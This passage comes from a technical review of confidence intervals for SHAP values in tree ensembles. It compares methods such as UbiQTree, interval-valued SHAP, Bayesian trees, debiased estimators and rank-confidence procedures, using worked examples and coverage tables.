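Even a well-chosen concentration would not capture the full effect of a new training sample, because it would only match the noise from having a limited number of trees. But the trees do contain some information about the data, since each was trained on a different bootstrap sample. If trees trained on a certain patient give age a much higher SHAP value than trees trained without that patient, the patient influences the forest's SHAP value for age. The infinitesimal jackknife adds up such influences over all the training rows to estimate how much a forest's prediction would vary between training samples. Because a forest's SHAP value is also an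 average over its trees, the same calculation should work for it. This requires a record of which rows each tree was trained on, and usually a lot of trees, but no retraining.

### Larger SHAP values naturally vary more

The correlations of 0.69 to 0.89 could occur even if the leading features are reliable. For example, three features might have average SHAP values of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.02, each with a standard deviation one fifth of its average. Importance and standard deviation would then be perfectly correlated, although all three features would be equally well determined in relative terms and unlikely to change sign. Noise alone can also create the correlation, since a feature whose SHAP value fluctuates widely around zero has a large average absolute value.

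In Dubey and colleagues' results for breast cancer survival, age, the number of lymph nodes examined and tumour size had sign stabilities of 96% to 98%, which they describe as highly consistent. Yet they also conclude that these three features have the most unstable explanations, because importance and standard deviation had a correlation of 0.79.

Fixed cut-offs have the opposite weakness, because they can pass features whose SHAP values have an unstable sign. Dubey and colleagues suggest retraining the model if a feature's standard deviation is 0.1 or more and asking an expert if it is between 0.05 and 0.1. Below that, they apparently allow automated decisions. On a dataset of ovarian cancer risk, where the forest had an F1 score of only 55.7%, the leading features for the low-risk class had standard deviations of 0.012 to 0.026. These are low enough for automated decisions, but the features'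 sign stabilities were between 43% and 54%. The standard deviations may be small just because the SHAP values are small.

Dividing each standard deviation by the feature's average SHAP value would make the comparison fairer, although this ratio becomes very large when the average is close to zero. UbiQTree can still quickly show how much the trees of a forest disagree about a feature, but its output shouldn't be charted as the forest's 95% interval.

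### Interval-valued SHAP: adding a few imaginary patients

Zhu and colleagues ask how much a SHAP value could change if the training data had included a few more rows whose outcomes are unknown. They keep the splits of each tree fixed and let only the leaf values move. A SHAP value is then a weighted sum of leaf values,

$$\phi_i=\sum_{\ell}a_{i\ell}\,w_\ell$$

where $w_\ell$ is now the value of leaf $\ell$. The coefficient $a_{i\ell}$ depends on the splits, the background data and the row under explanation, but not on the leaf values. The small tree from earlier sections is an example, with coefficients of 0.375, 0.125, −0.375 and −0.125 for $x_1$ at (1,1).

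Suppose a leaf contains $N$ training patients, $n$ of whom have the disease. Its value is $n/N$. If $m$ more patients with unknown outcomes land there, the value could be anything between

$$\frac{n}{N+m}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{n+m}{N+m}$$

A leaf with 30 cases among 50 patients has a value of 0.60, and two extra patients could move it to between 0.58 and 0.62. A leaf with 3 cases among 5 patients has the same value, but two extra patients could move it to between 0.43 and 0.71. SHAP values that depend on small leaves therefore get wider intervals.

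The user chooses the total number of imaginary patients, $s$, but not which leaves they land in. For the pessimistic version of the interval, the algorithm finds the placement that lowers the SHAP value most and, separately, the one that raises it most. Trying every placement would take too long. But each extra patient in a leaf has less effect than the one before, so the algorithm can place patients one at a time, each where it moves the SHAP value furthest. This greedy method finds the exact bounds for a single tree.

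For example, let each leaf of the small tree hold 20 training patients. In the leaf for (1,1), 16 have the disease, and in each of the other leaves 4 do. The SHAP value of $x_1$ at (1,1) is 0.225. To find the lower bound with $s=2$, the algorithm adds one healthy patient to the leaf for (1,1) and one patient with the disease to the leaf for (0,1), which gives 0.196. For the upper bound, it adds two patients with the disease to the leaf for (1,0), which gives 0.234. The interval extends further down than up because most patients in the leaf for (1,1) already have the disease, so adding a healthy patient changes the proportion more than adding another patient with the disease would.

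Zhu and colleagues also offer an averaging version, in which the imaginary patients are placed in leaves at random. It calculates the lower and upper bounds for each placement and averages each bound across placements, so its intervals are never wider than the pessimistic ones.

### Rankings with tiers

In one example, Zhu and colleagues trained a decision tree on a diabetes dataset of 768 patients and explained its prediction that a 21-year-old was not diabetic. With two imaginary patients, the sizes of the three largest SHAP values, all of which lowered the predicted risk, were:

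| Feature | Size of SHAP value | Pessimistic interval | Averaging interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 0.137 | 0.133–0.141 | 0.135–0.138 |
| BMI | 0.130 | 0.122–0.135 | 0.128–0.131 |
| Age | 0.059 | 0.053–0.073 | 0.057–0.060 |

The pessimistic intervals for glucose and BMI overlap slightly, but both are well above the interval for age. Zhu and colleagues therefore report that glucose and BMI are the two main factors, in no definite order, with age behind them. This seems more useful than a strict ranking, because it is only as precise as the intervals allow and the doctor still learns which two measurements mattered most in this tree.

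For a second patient, whom the tree predicted to be diabetic, glucose ranked clearly first, with an interval of 0.334 to 0.365. Family history came second at 0.099 to 0.114, narrowly above BMI at 0.084 to 0.095. The order of the second and third features holds with two imaginary patients, but might not with several more.

Separated intervals guarantee the order for the chosen number of imaginary patients, but overlapping intervals don't prove that the order can reverse, because the placement that makes glucose smallest may not be the one that makes BMI largest. Zhu and colleagues note that the correct comparison uses the same leaf values for both features. The difference between two SHAP values is also a weighted sum of leaf values, so the same greedy method can find its lowest possible value. If that value is above zero, the order cannot reverse. They leave a full study of this test to future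 work and use the simpler interval comparison in their experiments.

An analyst could also use this test to report stability by increasing $s$ until the top two features are no longer separated from the rest, then reporting the largest number of imaginary patients at which they still were.

### Why a high correlation does not make the width right

To check the intervals against retraining, Zhu and colleagues refitted each model on 100 bootstrap samples. For each test row, they recorded the gap between each feature's highest and lowest SHAP values. They then calculated the rank correlation between these gaps and the widths of the pessimistic intervals across that row's features.

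| Dataset | Features | Single tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Mortality | 79 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

For forests, the quick intervals are good at showing which of a prediction's SHAP values vary most under retraining. Part of this agreement is probably easy to achieve, because a feature that hardly affects the forest will have both a narrow interval and a small bootstrap gap. The size of a feature's SHAP value alone might therefore predict the gap quite well. Zhu and colleagues do not report how well it does, so we can't tell how much the imaginary patients add.

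The correlations also don't measure whether the intervals are wide enough. Suppose the bootstrap gaps for three features are 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, and the quick intervals have widths of 0.008, 0.004 and 0.002. The correlation is perfect, but each interval is 25 times too narrow to cover the gap. The correlations were similarly insensitive to width in the experiments, where using one, two or three imaginary patients changed them by at most 0.01, although each extra patient makes the intervals wider. The correlations therefore can't help an analyst choose $s$.

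In most leaves, two imaginary patients are too few to give a range as wide as a 95% interval. In the leaf with 30 cases among 50 patients, the possible values run from 0.58 to 0.62. The usual standard error of a proportion is $\sqrt{0.6\times0.4/50}$, or 0.07, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.46 to 0.74. A range that wide would require about 19 imaginary patients in that leaf.

No fixed number of imaginary patients would work for every leaf, either. The effect of an imaginary patient is inversely proportional to the size of the leaf, while the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of that size. In a leaf of 5,000 patients with the same share of cases, matching the 95% interval would take about 140 imaginary patients instead of 19. An analyst who wants realistic widths could refit the model a few dozen times and compare, but those refits would already give a better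 estimate of the uncertainty.

In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues simulated 2,000 rows with 50 features, of which only five affected the outcome. Replacing each SHAP value with the smallest absolute value in its interval raised the chance that a relevant feature ranked above an irrelevant one from 82% with ordinary SHAP to 83%. Calculating SHAP values on rows that each tree had not seen in training gave 85%. These figures are averages of five runs, so the differences may be partly noise. The benefit of the intervals was small at best.

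### What the fixed tree leaves out

Retraining changes the splits as well as the leaf values, and sometimes the change in splits matters much more. In the example with two identical columns, a tree that splits on $x_1$ gives $x_2$ a SHAP value of exactly zero, whatever the leaf values are. An interval that accounts only for uncertainty in the leaf values therefore has zero width for $x_2$. That would normally suggest complete certainty, but a retrained tree might split on $x_2$ instead and give it all the credit.

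The correlations are probably lower for single trees because a refitted tree can drop a feature altogether. A forest averages over 100 trees, so one changed split has little effect.

Zhu and colleagues fix the splits on purpose. They argue that in medicine, understanding a tree takes effort, so a hospital may want to keep the tree's structure until new data show that it no longer works well. Fixing the splits is correct if the hospital will update only the leaf values, but if it will retrain the whole model, the intervals omit important variation in the splits.

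For forests, the bounds are also approximate. The algorithm chooses the worst leaf in each tree separately, so an imaginary patient might have to be under 40 in one tree and over 60 in another. Allowing such impossible patients makes the intervals wider than the exact ones for the same $s$. SHAP values for boosted trees are also linear in the leaf values, but the leaves hold corrections to a running score instead of shares of cases, so the formula for adding patients would have to change. The experiments covered only single trees and forests.

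### Bayesian trees

Bayesian additive regression trees (BART) let the splits vary without separate refits. Like boosting, BART adds up many small trees, often 200, but it revises them repeatedly instead of building them once. It starts from a prior that favours small trees and proposes changes, such as adding a split, removing one or changing a leaf value. It accepts or rejects each change according to how well the new trees fit the data and the prior. After a warm-up period, every saved state is a complete model that is plausible given the data.

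Running TreeSHAP on 1,000 saved models gives 1,000 SHAP values for each feature and row, and the middle 95% of them form a credible interval. If some of the saved models use $x_2$ and others never do, a histogram of its SHAP values shows two separate clusters, which a fixed-tree interval would miss. Because each SHAP value comes from a whole model, this avoids UbiQTree's problem of reporting the spread of one or two trees.

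However, the interval describes the BART model, not an already deployed XGBoost model. Even if both models were fitted to the same data, they may divide credit differently, so putting BART's intervals on the XGBoost chart would mix two different explanations. Using BART for the predictions too is more consistent. Its usual prediction is the average over the saved models, so the average of their interventional SHAP values is exactly the SHAP value for that prediction.

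BART can also understate uncertainty when features are nearly identical. A run that has been splitting on $x_1$ may take a very long time to switch to $x_2$, because it would have to pass through trees that fit worse. All 1,000 saved models might then attribute the features' shared effect to $x_1$. Starting several runs from different random states makes this easier to spot, but requires some of the extra computation that retraining would.

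RuleSHAP, by Spadaccini and colleagues, is a compromise between the two approaches. It uses the branches of a forest as terms in a Bayesian regression. The list of branches is fixed when the regression starts, but their coefficients vary. With a single branch, the SHAP value's credible interval is the coefficient's interval, rescaled. With many branches, the software has to add up their contributions within each draw of the coefficients before taking the interval, because the errors of similar branches can cancel.

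RuleSHAP can still miss an effect, because its regression can't include a branch that the forest didn't generate. This is less restrictive than fixing one tree, since a forest usually contains many overlapping branches and the regression can shift weight among them. As with BART, the intervals apply to the new regression model, not to the forest that supplied its branches.

### Interval Shapley values for an ensemble

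A more general idea is to start with a range for the model's output and carry it through the Shapley formula. This has to be done for whole models. Suppose two plausible versions of the small tree have values of 8 and 10 in the leaf for (1,1). The SHAP value of $x_1$ is then between 3.00 and 3.75. The output with nothing known runs from 2 to 2.5, with one feature known from 4 to 5, and with both known from 8 to 10. If we put these ranges into the formula and let each one vary freely, the lower bound becomes

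$$\tfrac12(4-2.5)+\tfrac12(8-5)=2.25$$

and the upper bound becomes 4.5. The interval is three times too wide, because it combines the low leaf value in one part of the formula with the high leaf value in another. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by writing the SHAP value as a weighted sum of leaf values before looking for the bounds.

The range from the lowest to the highest SHAP value across a forest's trees is not a good substitute for retraining either, because adding trees can widen that range but never narrow it, even though it makes the forest's own SHAP values more stable.

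An earlier method, imprecise SHAP, starts with a classifier that predicts a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. When training data are scarce, the set is larger and the resulting intervals are wider. But the method measures changes in the prediction with a different formula from ordinary SHAP, and Zhu and colleagues note that it is unclear when its intervals contain the usual SHAP values of a tree model. The intervals therefore can't be used as error bars on a TreeSHAP chart.

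Dubey and colleagues describe another framework that keeps the model fixed and calculates SHAP values over a range of possible background distributions. They found that rankings can be very sensitive to the background, and that some related questions, such as whether one feature always outranks another, are NP-complete even for decision trees. NP-complete means only that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, though Dubey and colleagues mistakenly take it to mean that computers can't solve these problems. The resulting intervals can help when the background is in doubt, but they don't include variability from retraining.

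### Low confidence as a warning sign

The easiest warning sign to check is the prediction itself. Zhu and colleagues define a forest's margin for a yes-or-no outcome as the difference between the two predicted probabilities, so a risk of 90% has a margin of 0.8 and a risk of 55% has a margin of 0.1. They compared each test row's margin with the average width of its pessimistic SHAP intervals. The rank correlations were −0.74 for diabetes, −0.72 for mortality, −0.65 for ionosphere and −0.46 for breast cancer, so predictions near 50% generally had wider intervals.

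One likely reason is leaf size. A tree stops splitting once all the patients in a leaf have the same outcome, so the leaves that give confident predictions can stay large. It keeps dividing mixed groups until the leaves reach the minimum size, and small leaves give wide intervals.

This result concerns the width of the quick intervals, and Zhu and colleagues did not check whether the margin also predicts how much SHAP values change after retraining. The earlier results from Hwang and colleagues on the link between confidence and stability were mixed.

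Low confidence in a prediction can also come from noise that has little to do with the explanation. If a leaf contains 10,000 patients and half of them have the disease, its prediction is as unconfident as possible, but its standard error is only 0.005. A leaf with 9 cases among 10 patients gives a confident prediction of 90% with a standard error of about 0.09. A SHAP value that depends on the second leaf is much less certain, even though that leaf's prediction is more confident.

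The margin is therefore most useful for choosing which patients to examine first. An analyst who can examine refits for only some patients could start with those with predictions near 50%, then add a random selection of confident predictions to check whether their explanations are more stable.

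## When is a confidence interval for a SHAP value valid?

A 95% confidence interval is valid if its coverage, the share of intervals that contain the target over many repetitions of a study, is at least 95%. To calculate coverage, we have to specify the target and what changes between repetitions. An interval that covers the fixed-model target 95% of the time may rarely contain the population target. Nobody has worked out the coverage of the quick intervals from a single ensemble, and intervals based on the spread of a few hundred refits have no guaranteed coverage either.

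With real data nobody knows the true population value, so researchers check coverage by simulation. *Shapley value confidence intervals for attributing variance explained* (2020), which divides a regression's explained variance among its features, follows the standard procedure of drawing many samples from a known population, computing an interval from each and counting how many contain the true value. It also gives a confidence interval for the coverage itself, which is sensible because an estimate from 100 simulated samples can easily be four percentage points off.

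Most guarantees in this area are asymptotic, which means that coverage approaches 95% as the number of rows grows but may be lower for any particular dataset. One common reason for low coverage is that the interval is centred on the wrong value. For a normally distributed estimate, the coverage falls quickly as the bias grows:

| Bias, in standard errors | Coverage of a "95%" interval |
|---|---|
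| 0 | 95% |
| 1 | 83% |
| 2 | 48% |
| 3 | 15% |

### Why the textbook interval misses the population target

The obvious way to get an interval for mean absolute SHAP is to train a model, compute SHAP values for some new rows, and apply the usual standard error formula to their absolute values. If boosting has shrunk the (1,1) leaf of the small tree with independent features to 8 from the true average of 10, mean absolute SHAP is 2.0 in the model but 2.5 in the population.

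With 400 rows, the standard error is 0.05 and the interval runs from about 1.9 to 2.1. With 40,000 rows, it runs from 1.99 to 2.01. Both are good intervals for the fixed-model target, but neither contains 2.5, and explaining more rows only narrows the interval around 2.0.

A model usually improves with more training data, but not fast enough to solve this problem. Suppose its typical error is $n^{-1/3}$ with $n$ rows, the standard error is $n^{-1/2}$, and all of the model's error carries over into the average:

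| Rows | Standard error | Model's error | Model's error, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.100 | 0.0100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |

As the data grow from a thousand rows to a million, the bias grows from about 3 standard errors to 10, and coverage falls from about 11% to practically zero. If only the square of the model's error carried over, the bias would shrink from a third of a standard error to a tenth, and coverage would rise from 94% to 95%. Whitehouse and colleagues designed their method to leave only squared errors or products of errors.

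### Two corrections for the model's error

Their method is easiest to follow for mean squared SHAP, which averages the squares of the SHAP values instead of their sizes. The target is the population version, based on the true average outcome $\mu_0$ and the interventional value function. Take one row with features $X$ to explain and a second row, with features $X'$ and outcome $Y'$, as background. For this pair, the method computes

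$$\hat\phi(X)^2+2\hat\phi(X)\bigl\{\psi(X,X';\hat\mu)-\hat\phi(X)\bigr\}+\hat\alpha(X')\bigl\{Y'-\hat\mu(X')\bigr\}$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is the trained model, $\hat\phi(X)$ estimates the SHAP value at $X$, and $\psi$ is the SHAP value calculated against the single background row $X'$. The weight $\hat\alpha$ is explained below.

The first term is the plug-in estimate, and the second corrects errors in $\hat\phi$. Suppose the true SHAP value is 3 and the estimate is 3.3. Squaring the estimate gives 10.89 instead of 9. If the model is right, $\psi$ averages 3 over background rows, so the correction averages $2\times3.3\times(3-3.3)=-1.98$. The corrected value is 8.91, which reduces the error from 1.89 to $-0.09$, or $-0.3^2$, where 0.3 is the original error in $\hat\phi$.

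But $\psi$ comes from the trained model, which has errors. The third term corrects for them using the difference between real outcomes and predictions. The weight $\hat\alpha$ measures how strongly the answer depends on the model's prediction at each background row.

In the small tree, the true mean squared SHAP of $x_1$ is 7.81, but with the leaf at 8 the plug-in estimate is 5.00. If $\hat\phi$ is the model's own SHAP value, the first correction averages zero, so only the second changes the estimate on average. At (1,1), outcomes exceed the prediction by 2 on average, and $\hat\alpha$ is 5. These rows make up a quarter of the data, so the correction is $\tfrac14\times5\times2=2.5$. This raises the estimate to 7.50 and reduces its error from 2.81 to 0.31. If the leaf were at 9 instead, the model's error would be half as large, and the correction would reduce the estimate's error from 1.48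 to 0.08, a quarter of what remains with the leaf at 8.

The method accepts any kind of model for $\hat\mu$, including boosted trees. However, its interval surrounds the corrected estimate, so an analyst who adds the interval to a standard SHAP bar chart must also set the bar to that estimate.

### Separate data and pairs of rows

The theorem requires the analyst to estimate $\hat\mu$, $\hat\phi$ and $\hat\alpha$ from one set of rows and apply the formula to another. An unshrunk leaf predicts the average outcome of its training rows, so the differences between those outcomes and the prediction always sum to zero, even when the prediction is far from the truth. Using new rows avoids this problem because the leaf's prediction wasn't fitted to their outcomes.

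The formula uses two rows at a time, so the method averages it over every pair, with each row taking both roles. With 1,000 rows there are 499,500 pairs. They overlap heavily, and treating them as independent observations would make the interval far too narrow. Whitehouse and colleagues instead work out how much each row contributes to the final estimate, as the explained row, as background and through its outcome. If those contributions have standard deviation $\hat\sigma$, the 95% interval is

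$$\hat\theta\pm1.96\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the corrected estimate.

### How accurate does the model have to be?

For the leftover squared error to shrink faster than the standard error, the error in $\hat\phi$ has to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$. The uncorrected method would need it to shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$. With 10,000 rows, $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.1 and $n^{-1/2}$ is 0.01. The other conditions limit products of errors. For example, the error in $\hat\alpha$ times the error in $\hat\mu$ has to shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$, so a very good model can compensate for a mediocre estimate of $\alpha$.

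Even $n^{-1/4}$ can be hard to reach with many features. If we assume only that the true average outcome has a limited slope, the best possible error with $d$ features shrinks like $n^{-1/(d+2)}$. With seven features that is $n^{-1/9}$, which is too slow. The error can shrink faster if the true average outcome is smoother or depends on only a few features, but an analyst usually can't verify that from the data.

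Correlated features can also give a handful of outcomes a large effect on the estimate. Interventional SHAP runs the model on mixtures of two rows, but outcomes exist only for real rows. The weight $\hat\alpha$ therefore includes the ratio of a combination's frequency among mixtures to its frequency in the data. For two yes-or-no columns that agree in 98% of rows, the combination (1,0) makes up 25% of mixtures but only 1% of real rows, so the ratio is 25.

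If the columns are identical, no real row has the combination (1,0), so there are no outcomes to correct the model's prediction there. Whitehouse and colleagues assume that the mixtures and the real data cover the same combinations, so their theorem does not apply to identical columns, which make rankings from single models so arbitrary.

### Smoothing the absolute value at zero

For mean absolute SHAP, the correction uses only the sign of each SHAP value. In the small tree, the signs are never in doubt and the correction is exact. The plug-in estimate is 2.0, the weight at (1,1) is 1, and the correction is $\tfrac14\times1\times2=0.5$, which gives the true value of 2.5. But when a SHAP value is close to zero, its estimate can easily have the wrong sign, and then the correction goes in the wrong direction.

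Assuming that SHAP values stay away from zero would be unrealistic, since a feature may be irrelevant for some people. Whitehouse and colleagues instead replace the absolute value $|u|$, which has a sharp corner at zero, with the smooth function

$$|u|\tanh(\beta|u|)$$

The hyperbolic tangent, $\tanh$, rises from 0 towards 1. With $\beta=10$, a SHAP value of 0.5 counts as 0.50, but a value of 0.05 counts as only 0.023. A small $\beta$ therefore understates weak effects, but a large $\beta$ increases the leftover error because the curve bends more sharply at zero.

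The theory specifies how fast $\beta$ should grow with the sample size, but doesn't give a value for a particular dataset. If SHAP values don't cluster just beside zero, $\beta$ has to grow faster than $n^{1/4}$ but slower than $n^{1/2}$. The error in $\hat\phi$ then has to shrink faster than $n^{-3/8}$, which is about 0.03 with 10,000 rows. This is stricter than the requirement for mean squared SHAP, so intervals for mean absolute SHAP, the measure almost everyone plots, need a considerably better model.

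### What the simulations measured

In the same paper, Whitehouse and colleagues tested how accurately the method estimates individual SHAP values, but not how often its intervals contain the true mean absolute SHAP. They simulated five correlated features and a nonlinear outcome, fitted neural networks, and compared one feature's estimated SHAP values with near-exact ones at 200 points, averaging the results over six runs.

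| Method | Mean squared error, 500 rows | Mean squared error, 20,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected, all rows used for both steps | 0.681 | 0.141 |
| Uncorrected, half the rows used for each step | 1.745 | 0.288 |

The corrected method also trained on more data, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the correction. Whitehouse and colleagues report that the correction consistently improved accuracy.

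In these figures, the typical error of the corrected method fell roughly as $n^{-0.21}$ between 500 and 20,000 rows. Allowing for noise, this is compatible with the $n^{-1/4}$ threshold for mean squared SHAP, but it is well short of $n^{-3/8}$. The error could fall faster with other data and models. Still, the intervals for mean absolute SHAP have been proven valid only for very large samples, and their coverage has not been tested at realistic sample sizes.

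### Features with no importance at all

A feature that has no effect on the true average outcome has a population SHAP value of zero in every row, so its mean absolute SHAP is also zero. Researchers would most like to test for this value, but the usual theory fails there because the contributions of individual rows all become zero, and so does their variance. The estimate and its standard error both shrink towards zero faster than usual, and their ratio need not follow a normal distribution.

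Whitehouse and colleagues suggest replacing the estimated variance with a constant $c$ whenever it falls below $c$. (The printed formula takes the smaller of the two numbers, but the text describes taking the larger.) For an irrelevant feature, coverage then approaches 100%. But intervals for weak features are wider than necessary, and their width depends on an arbitrary choice of $c$. They leave for future work a proper test of whether a feature matters.

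An ordinary bootstrap works badly when a feature's true mean absolute SHAP value is zero. Suppose an irrelevant yes-or-no feature splits 400 rows evenly, and the outcome has a standard deviation of 5. A simple model estimates the feature's effect as the difference between the two groups' average outcomes, with a standard error of 0.5. Each SHAP value is plus or minus half that difference, so mean absolute SHAP averages 0.20 across samples even though the true value is zero.

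Even if the two averages happen to be exactly equal in the analyst's sample, the middle 95% of the mean absolute SHAP values across bootstrap refits would run from about 0.008 to 0.56. The interval excludes zero because the averages differ at least slightly in almost every refit, and taking absolute values makes every difference positive. For an irrelevant feature, the interval would therefore miss the true value of zero every time, whereas an interval for the signed difference would contain zero in about 95% of samples.

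A tree model that never splits on a feature gives it an interventional SHAP value of exactly zero. If this happens in more than 2.5% of refits, the bootstrap interval will reach zero. It rarely happens in an ensemble of hundreds of trees, because at least one tree usually splits on any given feature, even an irrelevant one. A bootstrap interval above zero is therefore no evidence that a feature matters. Adding a column of random numbers and refitting gives a rough idea of how much importance noise alone can produce, although an irrelevant feature that is correlated with a relevant one may get more.

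### Intervals for one patient's SHAP value

Mean absolute SHAP is a population average. *Shapley Curves* (Miftachov, Keilbar and Härdle, 2022) provides intervals with an asymptotic guarantee for the SHAP value at a single point, such as one patient's measurements. These intervals also target the population value, but it is defined with the conditional value function, so it differs from interventional SHAP when features are correlated.

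Miftachov and colleagues estimate the true average outcome by fitting straight lines to nearby data, and offer two ways to compute SHAP values from such fits. The first fits a separate regression for every subset of features, so seven features require 127 regressions and 30 require more than a billion. The second fits a single regression with all the features and averages over those outside each subset, which requires an estimate of how the features depend on one another. Both have the same variance in large samples, but the second has a larger bias because the full regression smooths too heavily for the smaller subsets. They expect the same problem in tree ensembles.

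Miftachov and colleagues construct the intervals with a wild bootstrap, which keeps each row's features and creates new outcomes by multiplying the residuals by random numbers, rather than redrawing rows. They then repeat the estimation on the new outcomes, so the intervals reflect noise in the outcomes. They report good coverage in simulations and apply the method to car prices.

A value at a single point is harder to estimate than an average because only nearby rows are informative. For a smooth function of seven features, quadrupling the data reduces the typical error of such an estimate by only about 22%, compared with 50% for an ordinary average. The intervals are for SHAP values of the smoothed regression, so they do not apply to a TreeSHAP value from XGBoost.

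### Shares of predictive accuracy

A researcher who wants to know which measurements are worth collecting may not need SHAP values. *Efficient Nonparametric Statistical Inference on Population Feature Importance Using Shapley Values* (Williamson and Feng, 2020) applies the Shapley formula to predictive accuracy instead. The value of a coalition of features is how well the best possible model could predict the outcome from those features alone, measured for example by $R^2$, the share of the outcome's variance explained by the predictions.

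In the small tree without noise, either feature alone gives an $R^2$ of one third and both together give 1, so each feature's share is one half. If noise doubles the variance of the outcome, each share falls to one quarter. Mean absolute SHAP is 2.5 in both cases, because the noise doesn't change the true average outcome.

As Whitehouse and colleagues point out, accuracy is much less sensitive to model errors than SHAP values are. The best model has maximum accuracy, so small departures from it barely reduce accuracy. If the best prediction is 10 and the model predicts 10.1, the expected squared error rises by only 0.01, and halving the departure quarters that rise. Shifting the tree's leaf by 0.1 moves mean absolute SHAP by 0.025, and halving the shift only halves the effect. This is why valid intervals for shares of accuracy were available years earlier.

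Evaluating every coalition would take too long, so Williamson and Feng sample a number of coalitions proportional to the number of rows. According to RDocumentation, their software estimates the accuracy of each sampled coalition by cross-fitting, which trains on some rows and evaluates on others, and then combines the results in a weighted regression. The intervals account for the uncertainty from sampling both coalitions and rows. When Williamson and Feng predicted deaths in hospital, different learning algorithms gave similar importance estimates, as expected if the quantity being estimated doesn't depend on the algorithm.

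### Three intervals for the best model's explanation

Marx and colleagues, whose simulation showed refitted models agreeing on a wrong answer, propose three intervals for the explanation of the best model in a chosen class. If the class contains the process that generated the data, that explanation is the population target.

The frequentist interval is based on all the models whose training loss is within some margin of the lowest achievable. These models resemble a Rashomon set, but the margin comes from learning theory and is wide enough for the set to contain the true model at least 95% of the time. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest importance the feature has across these models.

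The Bayesian interval needs a prior, a probability distribution over possible true models. The analyst updates the prior with the data, draws many models from the updated distribution, and uses the middle 95% of their SHAP values as the interval.

The conformal interval also needs a prior but avoids updating it, which can be very difficult for complex models. The analyst draws a "true" model from the prior, uses it to simulate outcomes for the real rows, trains a new model on those outcomes, and measures how far the new model's explanation is from the true model's. After perhaps 100 repetitions, the analyst finds a distance that at least 95% of these errors fall within. The interval extends that distance on either side of the explanation of the model trained on the real data.

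Marx and colleagues tested coverage by simulating 100 datasets of 100 rows each from different linear models. Two of the three features had a correlation of 0.99.

| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of 100 refits | 51% | 0.25 |
| Frequentist | 100% | 3.93 |
| Bayesian | 95% | 0.97 |
| Conformal | 96% | 1.05 |

The spread of the refits was only about a quarter of the width needed. The refits used ridge regression, which pulls the coefficients of nearly identical features towards each other, and every refit shared that bias. Overlap between the subsamples may also have narrowed the spread. The spread of refits can therefore be a very poor confidence interval for the population target, though other data and models would give a figure other than 51%.

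The frequentist interval needs no prior, but it was about four times as wide as the Bayesian and conformal intervals, and probably too wide to separate many features. The Bayesian interval depends heavily on the prior. When Marx and colleagues gave the prior the wrong mean, the Bayesian interval's coverage fell to 75%, while the conformal interval's rose to 99%. The conformal increase was luck, because that method guarantees coverage only on average over datasets drawn from the assumed prior.

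For tree ensembles, the conformal method is the most practical of the three because it works with any training algorithm. An analyst could draw functions from the prior used for Bayesian trees, treat each as the truth, simulate outcomes from it and retrain XGBoost on each simulated dataset. The resulting interval would surround the original model's mean absolute SHAP and allow for its systematic error, which ordinary refitting misses. The analyst would still have to judge whether the prior resembles the real world.

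### *P*-values for a summary of the model

*φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) adds regression-style statistics to a SHAP ranking. It takes the features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values and fits a linear regression of the trained model's predictions on those features. The table lists each feature's SHAP importance next to its regression coefficient, standard error, confidence interval and *p*-value.

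The interval applies to the coefficient, not to the SHAP value, and the two can differ greatly. If a model's output depends on the square of a feature distributed symmetrically around zero, the feature can have the highest SHAP importance but a coefficient of zero, which could have a large *p*-value.

The method also holds the model fixed. The regression first rescales every variable, including the predictions, to a standard deviation of 1. For the small tree with 400 explained rows, it gives each feature a coefficient of about 0.58 with a standard error of about 0.03. The *p*-value would be tiny even if the tree had learned its one nonzero leaf from a few chance outcomes. Kim and colleagues state that the coefficients describe the trained model, and that the *p*-values don't account for the features having been chosen by their SHAP values. Their bootstrap refits the linear summary but not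 the original model. The table is useful for seeing which way a model's predictions tend to move, but readers who see a *p*-value beside a SHAP bar may well think it applies to the SHAP value the bar shows.

### Confidence statements for ranks

Valid intervals for importance don't automatically give valid intervals for ranks, and bootstrapping the ranks directly can fail when many features have similar importance. Suppose 50 features have nearly equal importance, with one slightly ahead, and their estimates have independent errors of equal size. In any one sample, the estimate for the true leader will probably fall among the others. Bootstrap refits add new noise around that sample's estimates, so a feature in the middle will seldom rank first, because it has to exceed 49 others, some of which the original noise has already raised. The 95% bootstrap rank interval for the true leader would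 include first place in well under half of samples.

In *Confident Feature Ranking*, Neuhof and Benjamini build confidence intervals for feature ranks by comparing features in pairs. For each pair, they test whether one feature has a higher average importance than the other on the same rows, and they adjust for the number of tests (ten features make 45 pairs). A feature's best possible rank is one plus the number of features significantly more important than it, and its worst is the total number of features minus the number significantly less important.

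For example, suppose there are five features, A to E. A is significantly more important than all the others, and B, C and D are each significantly more important than E but can't be separated from one another. The rank intervals are 1 for A, 2 to 4 for B, C and D, and 5 for E. With the 50 near-ties, few comparisons would be significant, so most intervals would cover nearly all the ranks, which is correct but uninformative.

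The intervals are simultaneous, meaning they all contain the true ranks at once with the stated probability. But they apply to only one trained model, so retraining could still reorder the features even if every interval shrank to a single rank.

The same comparisons can use retrained models instead of rows. If an analyst trains 50 models on the same data with independent seeds, the differences between two features' importances are independent across models, and the tests apply to the average ranking over seeds on that dataset. Bootstrap refits aren't independent samples from the population, so the guarantee doesn't extend as easily to new data.

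*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) presents tests of whether the *K* highest-ranked features, and optionally their order, are correct with a chosen probability. It also provides procedures that keep sampling until the top *K* is settled. The tests hold the model fixed and cover only the random sampling in methods such as KernelSHAP and LIME, so they don't apply to exact TreeSHAP explanations, which involve no such sampling.

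| Method | Target | Model held fixed? | Variation covered | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook interval for mean absolute SHAP | Fixed-model | Yes | Rows explained | Asymptotic |
| Spread of bootstrap refits | Training-procedure | No | Training rows and outcomes; seeds if redrawn | None in general |
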